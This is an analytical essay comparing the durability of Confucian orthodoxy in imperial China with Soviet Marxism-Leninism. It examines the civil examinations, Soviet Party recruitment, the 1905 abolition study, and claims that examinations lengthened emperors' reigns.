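# Why Confucian orthodoxy lasted a millennium and Soviet Marxism-Leninism seventy years

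## The two orthodoxies and how long each lasted

Confucianism and Marxism-Leninism both became orthodoxies, meaning doctrines that a state teaches, rewards and protects from open challenge. Chinese emperors gave Confucian learning that standing, with interruptions, from the second century BC until 1905. The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in 1917 and later renamed their party the Communist Party, gave it to Marxism-Leninism until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The usual figures of a thousand years and seventy are both defensible, but Confucian orthodoxy lasted through many dynasties, while the Soviet figure is the lifespan of a single state.

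### What the doctrines taught

Confucius (traditionally 551–479 BC) was a teacher and official from Lu, a small state in what is now Shandong province. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* divides his thought into three parts: ritual as a way to train desires and feelings, a set of personal virtues, and a politics that takes its norms from the family as well as the state. Later Confucians spoke of five relationships: ruler and subject, parent and child, husband and wife, elder and younger brother, and friend and friend. All but the last are unequal, but in all five each person has duties to the other. By learning to respect his father and elder brother, a son learned much of what he would need as an official.

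In Confucian teaching, the ruler governed by example. If he put his own mind in order, those around him would follow, and then the people. Heaven could pass its mandate to another dynasty if he failed badly enough. Confucians placed the best society in the past, under sage kings whose ways a student could recover from old books. The good society was unequal, with everyone performing their own role well, and Confucians gave it no final stage or date of arrival.

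Marxism-Leninism was the official Soviet doctrine, which Stalin and his colleagues put together from the writings of Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and Lenin. It described history as a sequence of economic systems (primitive communal, slave, feudal, capitalist, socialist), with class struggle driving the change from one to the next. The sequence would end in communism, a society without classes, with enough for everyone and eventually no state. Lenin's main addition was that workers needed a disciplined party to lead them there. The doctrine therefore made the Party the ruler, with authority based on its claim to understand the laws of history. Engels had argued that the form of the family depends on the form of property, and that men's power in the household would disappear once private property did. Early Soviet laws made divorce easy, but in 1936 Stalin's government restricted it again and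 banned abortion.

In the Sixth Tone interview *Is Confucius Really Dead?*, the sociologist Zhao Dingxin says that Marxism, which centres on class struggle, is what his discipline calls a conflict theory, while Confucianism is a functional theory that accepts social ranks and tries to make them work.

The institutions differed as much as the ideas. China relied chiefly on the civil examinations, which tested candidates on the Confucian classics and gave access to legal privilege and office. It also had a state cult, in which representatives of the emperor made sacrifices to Confucius, his disciples and a list of approved commentators in a network of official temples. Wilson's *The Cult of Confucius* traces this network through two thousand years of edicts. From 630, the state schools of prefectures and counties had such temples too. But the government did very little of the teaching itself.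 The historian Benjamin Elman's *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (2014) describes official schools that had become little more than places for candidates to wait for the examinations, while boys learned to read the classics at home, in charity and temple schools, or in the schools of lineages (organised groups of families with a common male ancestor). Under the last dynasty there were more than 4,000 private academies.

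In the Soviet Union the Party kept nearly all of this in its own hands. It filled the important posts from a list, the nomenklatura, and controlled the schools, publishing houses and newspapers. University students in every subject took compulsory courses in the doctrine. Philosophers of other schools lost their posts, emigrated or were forced into exile in the 1920s and 1930s.

### Dating the Chinese orthodoxy

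Confucian orthodoxy is conventionally dated from 136 BC, when Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty abolished the court posts of scholars who taught anything other than the Confucian books. An earlier candidate is 195 BC, when the dynasty's founder offered a great sacrifice at Confucius's tomb. This is a poor starting point because, according to *The Fortunes of Confucianism During the Early Han* (Eno, 2010), he detested Confucians and once urinated into a scholar's ceremonial hat.

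Emperor Wu's motives may have had little to do with ethics. Eno (2010), in *The Reign of Wu-di, 141-87*, considers court politics the likeliest explanation. The young emperor's grandmother had filled the government with followers of rival schools, and a Confucian test for office let him replace them with men who owed him their positions. According to the University of Arkansas' *Historian Argues Confucianism Emerged After Reign of Emperor Wu*, the historian Liang Cai argues that Confucians became a governing group only after a witchcraft scandal of 91–87 BC had destroyed the established families at court, rather than through an edict. The orthodoxy therefore began about half a century later if it is dated from the Confucians' rise to power rather than from the proclamation.

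The Han fell in AD 220. For more than three centuries afterwards, aristocratic families dominated appointments, and Buddhists and Daoists competed for rulers' favour. Wilson writes that the state's preference for and adherence to Confucianism "waxed and waned significantly". A figure of two thousand years is accurate only if it refers to recurring patronage rather than continuous enforcement.

Sources disagree about when the examinations began. *The Rise and Fall of the East*, by the economist Yasheng Huang (2023), dates them from 587, under the Sui dynasty; *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia 2015) gives 605. The eighteen-year difference probably reflects a choice between administrative steps, since the Sui court first ordered each prefecture to send up three scholars a year and only later created the jinshi, which became the most prestigious degree. It matters little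 because the early system was small. The Tang dynasty produced about 6,600 jinshi in 289 years, or 23 a year. The Song, which followed after a period of division, produced about 38,500 in 319 years, or 121 a year. The examinations became the main route into the civil service under the Song, which makes that dynasty the most natural start for a "millennium" of Confucian rule.

A fixed doctrine came later still. Zhu Xi (1130–1200) did the most to systematise Neo-Confucianism, the Song reworking of Confucian thought. He wrote line-by-line commentaries on the Four Books: the *Analects*, the *Mencius*, the *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*. The Song court banned his teaching as "false learning" in the 1190s, then enshrined him in the Confucian temple in 1241. The Mongols, who conquered the Song and ruled as the Yuan dynasty, held no examinations at first. When they revived them in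 1313, they made the Four Books, with Zhu Xi's commentaries, the core of the syllabus.

Counting from 1313 slightly overstates how long the Confucian orthodoxy lasted. Elman calls the doctrine orthodox at that point "in name more than in practice". The Mongols awarded about 1,100 of the highest degrees, while the Ming dynasty that replaced them awarded some 25,000. The Ming held their first examinations in 1370–71 and later extended the syllabus to some 1,350 counties. When the Manchus conquered China in the 1640s and founded the Qing dynasty, they resumed the examinations at once. Elman attributes this partly to fear that their rule would be as short as the Mongols'.

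Candidates sat the last examinations in 1904, according to Times Higher Education's *Exam regime that outlived dynasties* (2002), and the Qing court abolished the system in September 1905. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhu Xi* gives 1908, which looks like a mistake.) Zhu Xi's commentaries were therefore the official standard for 592 years, and for about 535 of those years the examination system was large and working. Elman summarizes this history as a millennium of elite belief and five hundred years of orthodoxy across the empire.

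### Dating the Soviet orthodoxy

The Bolsheviks took power in November 1917, founded the Soviet Union in December 1922 and lost it in December 1991. Bolshevik rule lasted 74 years and the Soviet state 69, so "seventy years" is roughly right for both.

Marxism-Leninism as a named and finished system is younger than both. Lenin died in January 1924, and Stalin lectured trainee activists on the foundations of Leninism later that year. A decree of 1931 identified the official philosophy, dialectical materialism, with Marxism-Leninism. The version that everyone had to study, a Party history known as the *Short Course*, appeared on 1 October 1938, 53 years before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The Party withdrew the book after Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, and a new official history appeared in 1959.

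The doctrine also lost its legal protection shortly before the state collapsed. In March 1990 the Soviet parliament removed the constitutional clause that guaranteed the Party's leading role.

### Like against like

| What lasted | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctrines** | | |
| State patronage of Confucian learning | 136 BC–1905 | about 2,040, with long breaks |
| Examinations that included the Confucian classics | 587 or 605–1905 | about 1,300, with breaks |
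| Zhu Xi's commentaries as the standard | 1313–1905 | 592 |
| Bolshevik doctrine in power | 1917–1991 | 74 |
| Marxism-Leninism as codified in 1938 | 1938–1991 | 53 |
| **Regimes** | | |
| Tang dynasty | 618–907 | 289 |
| Song dynasty | 960–1279 | 319 |
| Yuan dynasty | 1271–1368 | 97 |
| Ming dynasty | 1368–1644 | 276 |
| Qing dynasty | 1644–1912 | 268 |
| Soviet state | 1922–1991 | 69 |

The Soviet state was short-lived compared with other regimes, but not exceptionally so. The Yuan lasted 97 years and the Sui, which began the examinations, only 37. The long dynasties lasted about four times as long as the Soviet state. As a state doctrine, Zhu Xi's orthodoxy lasted eight times as long as the Bolsheviks', which is a very large difference but well short of the fourteen to one implied by "a thousand years against seventy".

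Much of the eightfold difference comes from two changes of dynasty, in 1368 and 1644, when the victors could have dropped the old regime's doctrine but kept it. Marxism-Leninism faced its first change of regime on Soviet soil in 1991, and none of the fifteen successor states kept it as official doctrine. Much of what needs explaining is why new rulers in China found the old orthodoxy worth keeping. Three cases are thin evidence for any general law, and the two Chinese ones are not independent, since the Manchus knew the Ming example.

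Marxism-Leninism outlasted the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. The Chinese Communist Party, in power since 1949, still professes it and has now governed longer than the Bolsheviks did. Soviet Marxism-Leninism was tied to one regime, but the doctrine in general need not be.

### How much Confucianism changed

Wilson notes that the name "Confucianism" goes back to sixteenth-century Jesuit missionaries. The usual Chinese term, *Ru*, means something like "the learned" and is older than Confucius. Chinese governments promoted quite different teachings under that name.

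The Confucianism that won over Emperor Wu was full of cosmology, a subject on which Confucius himself had said little. It is traditionally credited to the scholar Dong Zhongshu, although specialists now doubt that he wrote some of the key texts. In this system the emperor linked heaven, earth and humanity, and floods, comets and earthquakes were warnings about his conduct. This exalted the emperor but also gave his ministers grounds to criticise him, since they were the ones trained to read the signs. According to Eno, reading omens grew over the following century until it overshadowed everything else in the school.

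Zhu Xi, by contrast, taught that everything in the world has a principle (*li*). In human beings this principle is an originally good nature, which the physical stuff (*qi*) they are made of can cloud, and which study and self-discipline make clear again. His vocabulary owed much to centuries of argument with Buddhists, whose teachings he had himself followed for about ten years. In the syllabus, the Four Books, which deal more with the inner life, took first place over the Five Classics, which are older works of history, ritual, poetry and divination. According to the University of California Press's description, Elman's earlier book on the examinations treats the tests of 1370 to 1904 as a substantial break with the literary examinations of the Tang and Song.

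Both the examinations and the temple's list of approved thinkers kept changing after that. The Ming dropped poetry from the examinations and the Qing restored it in 1756. From 1787 candidates had to master all five Classics. Wang Anshi, a reforming Song chancellor, entered the temple's list near the top in 1104, lost rank in 1126 and was off it by 1241. The court removed thirteen scholars in 1530 and restored several in 1724.

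How long Confucian orthodoxy lasted depends on what has to stay the same. Official respect for Confucius and the classics lasted two thousand years, with gaps, while Zhu Xi's commentaries stayed on the syllabus for 592 years. The same standard has to apply to Soviet doctrine, which also changed. In 1961 the Party replaced the "dictatorship of the proletariat" with a "state of the whole people" and went on calling the result Marxism-Leninism. A strict test widens the relative gap, because Stalin's *Short Course* stayed on the syllabus for only about eighteen years. Chinese scholars usually made changes by reinterpreting old books, which let them present new ideas as a recovery of the original, whereas the Soviet leadership had to replace recent textbooks that citizens had studied at school.

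The claim that Confucian orthodoxy lasted needs a further qualification. Eno thinks the label "Confucian China" is misleading for any period, because emperors governed largely by the methods of Legalism, a rival school that relied on law, punishment and central power. Zhao therefore calls it a "Confucian-Legalist state". The most durable parts of the orthodoxy were the texts that officials had to know and the duties (to parents, elders and ruler) that they had to profess, but these don't show how far officials governed by it. Elman warns against assuming that control of thought was seamless even in the examination halls, where tired examiners often graded haphazardly.

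### Three proposed explanations

Three explanations of the difference in lifespan recur.

- **Voluntary recruitment:** ambitious Chinese families paid for their sons' training in the doctrine themselves, because success in the examinations brought status and office.
- **Fit with family and locality:** Confucian teaching matched the authority of fathers, elders and lineages, so that households and villages passed it on without orders from the capital.
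- **Absence of testable promises:** Confucian rulers promised no quantity of goods by a stated date, whereas Soviet leaders made promises that ordinary people could check against their own lives.

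## How examinations and the Party recruited an elite

Ambitious people in both imperial China and the Soviet Union learned the official doctrine largely because it helped their careers, so voluntary recruitment alone cannot explain why Confucian orthodoxy lasted so much longer. The Chinese route differed in that families paid for the training themselves, examiners marked papers without knowing who had written them, and the great majority who failed could still use what they had learned.

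### How a candidate earned a degree

Boys began preparing for the examinations at home at three or four, so their mothers had to be able to read and write, Yasheng Huang says in ChinaTalk's interview *Autocracy and Stagnation*. Between the ages of 16 and 21, a boy from a wealthy family went through a capping ceremony that marked him as an adult. According to Elman, the ceremony implied that he had mastered the Four Books and one of the Five Classics, the minimum for any candidate until 1756.

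Preparing for the examinations cost money and kept a boy from other work for years. Bai and Jia cite an estimate that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to put one son through the entry examination, and that 30–40% of households in the late Qing owned more than that. The estimate comes from a single region, so it is only rough. Lineages sometimes paid for a promising boy from a poor family. Huang, interviewed by China Leadership Monitor (2023), gives the state more of the credit, describing a national network of preparatory schools at government expense, but Elman notes that these schools took only candidates who could already read classical Chinese, which left the long and costly part of the training to families.

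Women, Buddhist and Daoist clergy, and people in occupations the state classed as "mean" could not sit the examinations. Merchants' sons could sit them from the Ming onwards. Eligible candidates faced no limit on age or number of attempts.

A candidate began with preliminary tests in his county and prefecture. He remained a commoner after passing them. UC San Diego's *Brief Outline of XIXth-Century Chinese Civil Service Examinations* (2000) estimates that, at any one time, about 2% of the population had passed these tests but no higher ones. To reach high office, he then had to pass three levels of examination. The figures below combine UC San Diego's numbers with Bai and Jia's count of about 27,000 jinshi from 112 national examinations under the Qing.

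| Examination | Held | Places each time | Average age at passing | What it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry (prefecture) | Twice every three years | about 25,000 before 1850, 30,000 after | 24 | Gentry status and legal privileges |
| Provincial | Every three years | about 1,400 to 1,500 | 31 | Eligibility for lower office |
| National (Beijing) | Every three years, with extra sittings | about 240 | 35 | The jinshi degree and a good chance of high office |

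Clerks copied out every script before marking so examiners could not recognise a candidate's handwriting. Sons of officials in the central government had to compete in their fathers' home prefectures. The emperor himself supervised the last stage, the palace examination, which ranked the successful candidates. Corruption still happened, and the penalties could be severe. In 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu province for selling degrees.

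Huang and Clair Yang of the University of Washington tested whether family background affected scores. Huang told ChinaTalk that they found no effect in the two anonymous rounds. In the palace examination, where the examiners knew who the candidates were, men from wealthy families did worse. Huang thinks emperors were reluctant to give the most important posts to men with a power base of their own.

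These results cover only men who sat the examinations. Wealth mattered most in the years of study before that, and Bai and Jia accept that sons of the existing elite were more likely to succeed. In the research they cite, 40–60% of successful candidates had fathers and grandfathers without degrees, but critics reply that many of these men had more distant relatives with them. A rich man could also buy a degree that let him skip the entry examination and take the provincial one. The system was open by the standards of its time, but the social mobility it produced was mostly within the better-off part of society.

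The government set a quota of passes for every county, usually 8, 12, 15 or 20, and gave each prefecture some extra places for which all its counties competed. The quotas of 1724 stayed in force until 1851, when the government began raising them to reward contributions to the war against the Taiping rebels. It last revised them in 1873. Similar rules applied to higher degrees. Elman's *Examination Systems, China* describes how the Ming court in 1425 reserved 40% of the highest degrees for the north, because candidates from the richer south would otherwise have taken most of them. Quotas limited the number of privileged men, but also ensured that even a poor and remote county produced a few new gentry at each sitting, so most boys who studied could know of somebody local who had passed.

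A man who passed the entry examination became a licentiate, exempt from taxes and corporal punishment. Few licentiates ever held office. They earned their living by managing local affairs, working as secretaries to officials, and teaching. In the mid-nineteenth century the gentry and their immediate families made up about 2% of the population. Since a man could not leave his degree to his son, each generation had to learn the doctrine to keep the family's position.

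### What the state gained from those who failed

If one candidate in fifty passes, the state gives one man a tax exemption and protected status, and in return gets fifty men who have spent years memorising its doctrine at their families' expense.

Bai and Jia estimate that two million or more men registered for each entry examination in the mid-Qing, competing for about 30,000 places, or one place for every 67 candidates. Elman's figures imply higher pass rates. Under the Ming, about 1.5 million men took the local tests and 75,000 went on to the provincial examinations, or one in 20. By 1850 the numbers were 4.5 million and 150,000, or one in 30. But the provincial candidates included men who had passed the local tests years before, so Elman's ratios probably overstate the chance of passing at any one sitting.

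The one-in-67 pass rate, however, overstates how few men the state had to reward, because many candidates sat the examination repeatedly. If everyone had an equal chance each time, a man who sat ten times would have had a 14% chance of passing at least once. Counting the men alive at a given time avoids counting repeat candidates more than once. According to figures from UC San Diego, China in the early nineteenth century had about eight million men who had passed only the preliminary tests and about 527,000 civilian licentiates. With roughly 16 unrewarded men for each licentiate, the state could still spread its doctrine while rewarding only a small share of the men who studied it.

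Many of the men who failed still had a stake in the system. They could try again, and Elman describes grandfathers, fathers and sons sitting the same licensing test in the same hall. A man who had given up could still hope for his son. Failed candidates also made a living from their education as teachers, doctors, notaries, managers of lineage property, and writers of legal complaints. Teachers had the most direct interest, since a village schoolmaster who had failed five times lived by preparing other people's sons for the same examination and would have lost much of his income if the court had stopped holding it.

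Emperors were less sure of these men's loyalty. According to Elman, they worried that failed candidates would rebel, and some did. Hong Xiuquan failed the entry examination four times, came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus, and led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which some twenty million people died. Although his movement rejected Confucian orthodoxy, it still held civil examinations to choose officials, basing them on Christian teaching.

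Training also did not guarantee belief. Huang argues in China Leadership Monitor that the examinations taught generations of Chinese, including those who failed, to defer to authority and not to question doctrine. Elman's evidence suggests a looser hold. He finds that dissenting views multiplied among the classically educated, and that scholars kept writing poetry during the nearly four centuries when the examinations left it out. Some failed candidates wrote bawdy plays. The examinations did reliably produce a large class of men who knew the same books and had reasons to want those books to keep their value.

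### The abolition of 1905 as a test

In September 1905 the Qing court abolished the civil service examinations, and with them the reward for studying the Confucian classics. Liu Dapeng, a member of the gentry in a Shanxi village, heard the news about a week later. By December he was writing in his diary that the new organisations students were joining would bring disasters.

Bai and Jia used the abolition of the examinations to test whether hopes of advancement had kept men loyal. If they had, the prefectures where those hopes had been strongest should have turned against the dynasty most. Bai and Jia measured hope by the number of entry-level places per head in each of 262 prefectures. This number varied widely because the quotas followed crude administrative steps and hardly ever changed. The average was 136 places per million people, with a standard deviation of 141. To measure disloyalty,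 they used the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined the main revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. A prefecture with many places per head might always have been more rebellious, perhaps because it was richer or better informed, so a simple comparison after 1905 would prove little. The method asks instead how much more such a prefecture changed:

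effect = (change in high-quota prefectures) − (change in low-quota prefectures)

Suppose, using invented figures, that after the examinations were abolished in 1905 the yearly chance of producing a revolutionary rose from 6% to 40% in high-quota prefectures and from 5% to 31% in low-quota ones. The increases are 34 and 26 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the higher quota is 8 points. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed equally had the examinations continued. The real calculation uses the full range of quotas rather than two groups. It also allows for trends within each province and for different shifts after 1905 in prefectures that were populous, coastal, urban or open to foreign trade.

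In the 2015 working paper, roughly doubling the places per head (an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm) raised a prefecture's chance of producing any revolutionary in a given year by 7.7 percentage points, about 48% of the average chance of 16%. The number of revolutionaries rose by a similar proportion. The version Bai and Jia published in *Econometrica* in 2016 keeps the 262 prefectures and the main finding, and attributes the effect to the "would-be elites" whom the abolition had harmed.

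The timing is the most awkward part of the study. The largest revolutionary organisation, Sun Yat-sen's Revolutionary Alliance, was officially founded in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition, and its recruits dominate the figures for that year. A new organisation that appealed to educated young men might have grown fastest in high-quota prefectures even without the abolition. Bai and Jia therefore examined the Alliance's recruitment month by month. They found that high-quota prefectures supplied a disproportionate share of the members who joined after the abolition, but not of those who joined in July and August. Two months is a short baseline for such an important check. A longer series, covering 92 counties in Guangdong province from 1894, also shows no effect of quotas until the abolition, even in 1895, 1898 and 1901, when other political shocks might have produced one.

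Bai and Jia also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They found no link between quotas and where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians, broke out. This makes it unlikely that high-quota prefectures were simply more violent or more hostile to foreigners. The test is weaker evidence about revolutionary politics among the educated, because most Boxers were landless peasants.

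A further check used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that influenced the quotas but had no other way of influencing revolution, so that any link between it and revolution must run through the quotas. Bai and Jia used two:

- **Small rivers:** counties usually formed around rivers, and every county had a quota. A prefecture with many small rivers, relative to the total length of its rivers, therefore tended to have more counties and more places.
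- **Early examination results:** the Ming introduced regional quotas between 1425 and 1436. Prefectures whose results had improved between 1368–98 and 1399–1425 got more places, partly through luck in having a few exceptional candidates at the right time.

With both instruments, the estimated effect roughly doubled. Bai and Jia suggest that high-quota prefectures had political connections that still helped their men after 1905, which would have hidden part of the effect in the simpler calculation. The river instrument has a weakness, since more counties also meant more magistrates and more government offices per head. Bai and Jia found no sign that it reflected differences in transport, crops or climate, but they could not rule out every other explanation.

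They then considered who rebelled. Other humiliations did not have similar effects, as they should have if the abolition had merely shown that the state was weak. Tax revenue did not move with quotas after 1905 either. The number of jinshi and senior officials from a prefecture does not explain the pattern, though men who already held degrees might have resented the reform. Prefectures that sent more students to Japan produced more revolutionaries, but this was equally true before 1905.

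There is direct evidence that prospects got worse for the men who had still hoped to pass. In 1904 a prefecture's exam places per head predicted how many of its men entered the political elite. By 1907 the link was half as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The court had begun to give equivalent degrees to people who had studied abroad, which few ordinary families could afford. Hu Hanmin, a revolutionary leader, later asked "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?"

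Early uprisings in 1911, which Bai and Jia took from a map in a Tokyo newspaper, follow the same pattern. Areas with twice as many exam places per head were about five percentage points more likely to have an uprising, compared with an average likelihood of 15%. This is only a correlation, since it compares areas at a single moment.

This is fairly strong evidence that the examinations had won some loyalty, but it shows less about how much. The 1,277 recorded revolutionaries were few compared with the two million or more men who registered for each entry examination, and most disappointed candidates never joined a revolutionary group. The study also cannot show how much of the loyalty was to Confucian teaching and how much was to a career, because the court ended the examinations and the reward for passing them on the same day. But some men changed sides within months, which suggests that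 the career mattered a good deal.

The abolition also affected men who had already passed. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (2022) studies the local elites who collected the surtaxes that paid for schools, roads and other local needs. While the examinations lasted, a man caught stealing this money could lose his chance of a higher degree. After 1905 he had much less to lose. After the abolition, there were more protests against local elites in prefectures where the prospects of promotion had been better. Protests are an indirect measure of corruption, and the government was also raising local taxes in these years to pay for its reforms. Still, the result fits Bai and Jia's and suggests that the hope of promotion had restrained men who passed as well as attracting those who failed.

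### How the Soviet Party chose its members

The Soviet route also began in childhood, but it took in far more people. Children joined the Octobrists at seven and the Pioneers at nine or ten, and could enter the Komsomol, the Party's youth league, at 14. By the early 1980s the Komsomol had about 40 million members, more than half of the eligible age group. Membership was officially voluntary, but university applicants needed a character reference countersigned by Komsomol officials, so staying out was risky.

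The Party itself was more selective. Under the 1966 rules, an applicant had to be at least 18, and anyone aged 23 or under could enter only through the Komsomol. Applicants needed recommendations from three people who had been Party members for at least five years and had worked with them for at least one. The Party branch, usually at the applicant's workplace, then voted, and the district committee had to confirm the result. A successful applicant spent a year as a candidate member, without a vote, and then went through the whole procedure again.

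The Party had about 730,000 members and candidates in 1921 and 3.5 million in 1933. Purges helped cut the total to 1.9 million by 1938. It recovered to 6.9 million in 1953, the year Stalin died, and peaked at 19.5 million in 1989, when about one adult in ten belonged. This was a much larger share of the population than the Chinese gentry had ever been.

University students had to study the doctrine whether or not they joined the Party. The compulsory courses covered Party history, Marxist-Leninist philosophy, political economy and, from the 1960s, a subject called scientific communism. The state charged no tuition fees after 1956, paid most students a stipend, and in return assigned graduates to jobs, normally for three years.

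Real power lay with the nomenklatura. Party committees at every level, from the district up to the Central Committee, kept lists of the posts they controlled, including factory directors, newspaper editors, judges, university rectors and collective farm chairmen. When a post became vacant, the committee's personnel staff proposed somebody from a reserve of approved people, and the ministry or elected body formally responsible then made the appointment. The lists were secret and nobody advertised the posts. Michael Voslensky, a Soviet historian who emigrated in the 1970s, estimated that about 750,000 people held nomenklatura posts around 1970. The Party then had about 14 million members, so about one member in 19 held such a post.

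Good evidence suggests that many people joined the Party for their careers. The American political scientist Jerry Hough estimated in the 1970s that about half of Soviet men over 30 with a higher education were members, a far higher share than among manual workers. This embarrassed the Party, which gave its branches targets for recruiting workers. Engineers and academics could wait years for a place, while branch secretaries had to talk workers into applying. Workers had little reason to join, since few manual jobs required membership and dues took up to 3% of their pay.

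Not everyone joined the Party to advance a career. More than three million people became full members during the war against Germany, many of them soldiers at the front, where membership brought more danger than advantage. By the end, however, loyalty was weak. Between January 1990 and July 1991 the Party lost more than four million members, over a fifth of the total. It had just given up its constitutional monopoly, and with it much of its power to help people's careers. But some of those who left were reformers who had lost patience with its politics, so careerism does not explain all the departures.

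### Where the two routes differed

Both systems attracted ambitious volunteers, and the Soviet one taught its doctrine to a much larger share of the population. Applicants to sought-after Soviet universities also took competitive examinations, with several candidates for each place, and some families paid for private tutors. But an aspiring physicist competed mainly in mathematics and physics, and learned Marxism-Leninism later as an extra requirement. In China a clever boy competed by writing about Confucian texts, so even families who cared only about success had to take the texts seriously.

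The method of selection probably affected how people felt about failing. Chinese examiners graded scripts without knowing who wrote them, so a candidate who failed could blame bad luck or a weak essay, and many turned to fortune-tellers and dreams for an explanation. The colleagues and local officials who rejected a Soviet applicant knew him, which seems likely to have caused more resentment, though nobody has measured it.

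Chinese families spent years of income on education in the classics and would have lost that investment if the classics lost their value, whereas Soviet students invested only their time and the state bore the cost. People tend to defend what they have paid for, but there is no direct evidence of how much this mattered in either country. It is more certain that the families' spending saved the Chinese state money, so that it could afford to spread its doctrine through a very large and mostly poor population with a small bureaucracy.

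The greatest difference was in what people kept when they failed or when the system ended. A Chinese candidate who failed the examinations lived off his knowledge of the classics, which was worth most while the state examined it. A Soviet engineer who never got into the Party was still an engineer, and he lost nothing professionally when Marxism-Leninism went because his skills did not depend on it. Many who had risen within the Party also did well after it fell. Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White reported in 1996 that about three-quarters of Boris Yeltsin's government and about three-fifths of Russia's new business elite came from the old nomenklatura. When Yeltsin suspended the Party in August 1991 and banned it in November, very few of its roughly 15 million members resisted. Their passivity shows that most of them could see a future without the Party, but it does not prove that they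 had never cared about it, since by then it had little left to offer them.

A Chinese degree holder's status also depended less on his superiors than a Soviet official's did. He kept his degree and its privileges whether or not any official liked him, and lost them only for serious misconduct. A Soviet official's flat, clinic and access to special shops came with his post, and the committee that had appointed him could remove him. The contrast was weaker at the top, because a Chinese minister served at the emperor's pleasure and the emperor also made the final decision in the palace examination. It also weakened after Leonid Brezhnev made Soviet officials' jobs much safer. In 1976 more than four-fifths of the full members of the Central Committee kept their seats. Even then, officials could not own the enterprises they ran or leave them to their children, and after 1991 many did better as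 owners than they had as officials.

Chinese degree-holders also had more say in the official doctrine than Party members did. Elman writes in *Examination Systems, China* that scholars cared whether a dynasty upheld the orthodoxy because they had formulated it themselves. Local elites and examiners pressed for changes in the syllabus, and the court often accepted them. Soviet textbooks came from the Party's central apparatus, and ordinary members had no part in writing them.

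These differences help to explain why new dynasties kept the old orthodoxy. When the Manchus took Beijing in 1644, they found a very large number of men who had trained for an examination and wanted it held. Holding it took little effort and gave these men a reason to accept their new rulers, who did not have to persuade anyone of a new doctrine. The governments that replaced the Soviet Union also needed trained people, but the engineers, managers and officials they inherited could work without Marxism-Leninism. Reviving the doctrine would have won over only a small number of professional ideologists and convinced believers.

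A Marxist-Leninist party can also adopt open competition. In 2023, according to UC San Diego, about 2.6 million people in China applied for 37,100 government posts through the civil service examinations. That is one post for every 70 applicants, very close to the odds at the Qing entry examination. Huang sees these tests as part of a system that the Chinese Communist Party adapted from the imperial one. But the modern examinations mainly test reasoning and the ability to write about policy, and most candidates already have a university degree in another subject. Those who fail can find work unrelated to the Party's doctrine, so they have less reason than a Qing schoolmaster to care whether that doctrine survives.

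## Whether the examinations made emperors safer

Emperors had more to fear from great families and generals than from failed candidates. In *The Rise and Fall of the East*, Huang argues that the examinations protected emperors from these rivals too, by absorbing men who might have challenged the throne, and that reigns grew longer as a result. If he is right, emperors had a selfish reason to keep the examinations and the orthodoxy that came with them, whether or not they believed in Confucianism.

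### Huang's argument and his test of it

Huang and Yang argue in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* that the examinations protected emperors by filling the government with men who had no independent land, wealth or inherited office from which to threaten them. They add that steady turnover stopped any family from building such a base. In medieval Europe, nobles often deposed kings, who responded by sharing power through parliaments. In Huang and Yang's account, Chinese emperors gained longer reigns without sharing power. The Christian Science Monitor's review of Huang's book adds that the state employed so many of the educated that society had no independent intelligentsia to support a rival.

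Part of the evidence is the finding, described above, that rich men did worse in the palace examination. Huang and Yang studied 12,752 Ming candidates and estimated each man's wealth from how many wives he had. This is a rough measure, and the result concerns whom emperors promoted rather than how long emperors survived.

*Noble No More* (Chen, Fan and Zhichen Huang, 2023) gives firmer support to the idea that power shifted towards the throne. It traces the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644, and finds that elites of the examination era, who had mastered the orthodoxy, were more exposed to purges outside the law and died younger than the aristocrats they replaced. Chen, Fan and Huang argue that this happened because nobles had checked the emperor's power and examination graduates could not.

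According to *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned web comparison of three datasets, Huang found that reigns averaged 16 years up to and including the Sui dynasty, which began the examinations, and 25 years afterwards. His t-test gave a p-value of 0.043, meaning that if the two periods did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 23 tries.

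The test has only 13 observations, because each dynasty or period counts once, however many emperors it had. Six fall before the dividing line and seven after it. The New dynasty, which had a single ruler, has the same weight as the Qing. The period of division between the Han and the Sui, with about 90 rulers in 361 years, is also one observation. Two Qing emperors who reigned for 61 and 60 years raise the later average. Without the Qing, it drops from 25 years to about 23.

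The averages are also uncertain. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* sets Huang's figures beside averages from a dataset of individual rulers by the Harvard political scientist Yuhua Wang. (Huang's figures for the Han and the Song each cover both halves of the dynasty.)

| Dynasty | Huang's average reign (years) | Average in Wang's data (years) | Rulers in Wang's data | Share deposed by elites |
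|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 7 | 6.0 | 3 | 33% |
| Western Han | 24 | 17.1 | 14 | 7% |
| Sui | 17 | 16.0 | 4 | 25% |
| Tang | 19 | 13.8 | 23 | 30% |
| Northern Song | 28 | 23.2 | 20 | 0% |
| Southern Song | 28 | 17.2 | 24 | 21% |
| Yuan | 28 | 8.9 | 9 | 22% |
| Ming | 22 | 18.2 | 18 | 0% |
| Qing | 36 | 28.7 | 9 | 11% |

Huang's figure for the Yuan looks like a mistake. A 97-year dynasty with an average reign of 28 years would have had three or four emperors, but Wang's data lists nine. Wang's data has oddities too. The Northern Song had only nine emperors, so the 20 rulers listed for it must include those of neighbouring states. Still, if Wang's averages replace Huang's throughout (keeping 16 years for the New dynasty), the means become about 14 and 17 years and the p-value rises to about 0.3, which means a gap of that size is quite likely to arise by chance.

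Even a solid difference would not show that the examinations caused it. The examinations stayed small until the Song, so if they protected emperors, most of the improvement should have come then. Elites did depose far fewer rulers under the Northern Song than under the Tang, which is the table's best evidence for Huang's argument. But they deposed only one ruler in 14 under the Western Han, long before the examinations existed.

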